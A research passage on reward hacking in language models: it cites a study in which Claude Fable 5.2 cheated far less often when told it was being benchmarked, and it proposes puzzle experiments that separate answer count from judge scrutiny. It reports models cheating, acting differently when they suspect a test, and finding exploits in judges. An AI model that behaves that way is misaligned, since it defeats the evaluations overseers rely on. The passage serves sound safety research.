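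Longer reasoning may also give a model more opportunity to notice that it's in a test, which can change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study done over a couple of days, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but they may have noticed without saying so.

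Two of the experiments come closer to isolating one factor. Khattar and colleagues changed the number of candidates but kept the same simulator. Helff and colleagues changed only what the verifier measured during training. Neither experiment changed how many times the evaluator checked each candidate.

The train puzzles would suit an experiment that varied the number of answers and the amount of scrutiny separately, because renaming the trains exactly identifies, with little computation, answers that list trains instead of stating a rule. Researchers could have a model write 1,000 answers to each puzzle and keep this pool fixed. A separate judge would read each answer and estimate whether it labels the trains correctly, with some random variation between readings. The researchers would then select the highest-scoring of 10, 100 or 1,000 answers, using the average of 1, 10 or 100 readings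 of each. They would use the renaming verifier only after selection, to count the real rules and shortcuts among the selected answers.

Varying the number of answers while holding the number of readings fixed would isolate the effect of generation, and doing the reverse would isolate the effect of scrutiny. Every condition would draw on the same pool, so differences in whether the model noticed it was being tested could not affect the comparison.

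If a puzzle's pool contains a list but no real rule, more readings should make the list more likely to be chosen, because it labels every train correctly and the other answers don't. If the pool contains both, the two should get the same score, so more readings should eliminate the wrong rules without favoring the list. Researchers would have to report the two kinds of puzzle separately, or the effects could cancel out.

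Two additions would cover the remaining questions. Replacing one reading in ten with a renaming test would measure how much a different kind of check helps when the total number of checks is fixed. Letting the model see the judge's verdicts and write further answers would show how often checking leads it to new exploits. Some models could see only a score and others the judge's full explanation, to test whether the explanations make exploits easier to find.
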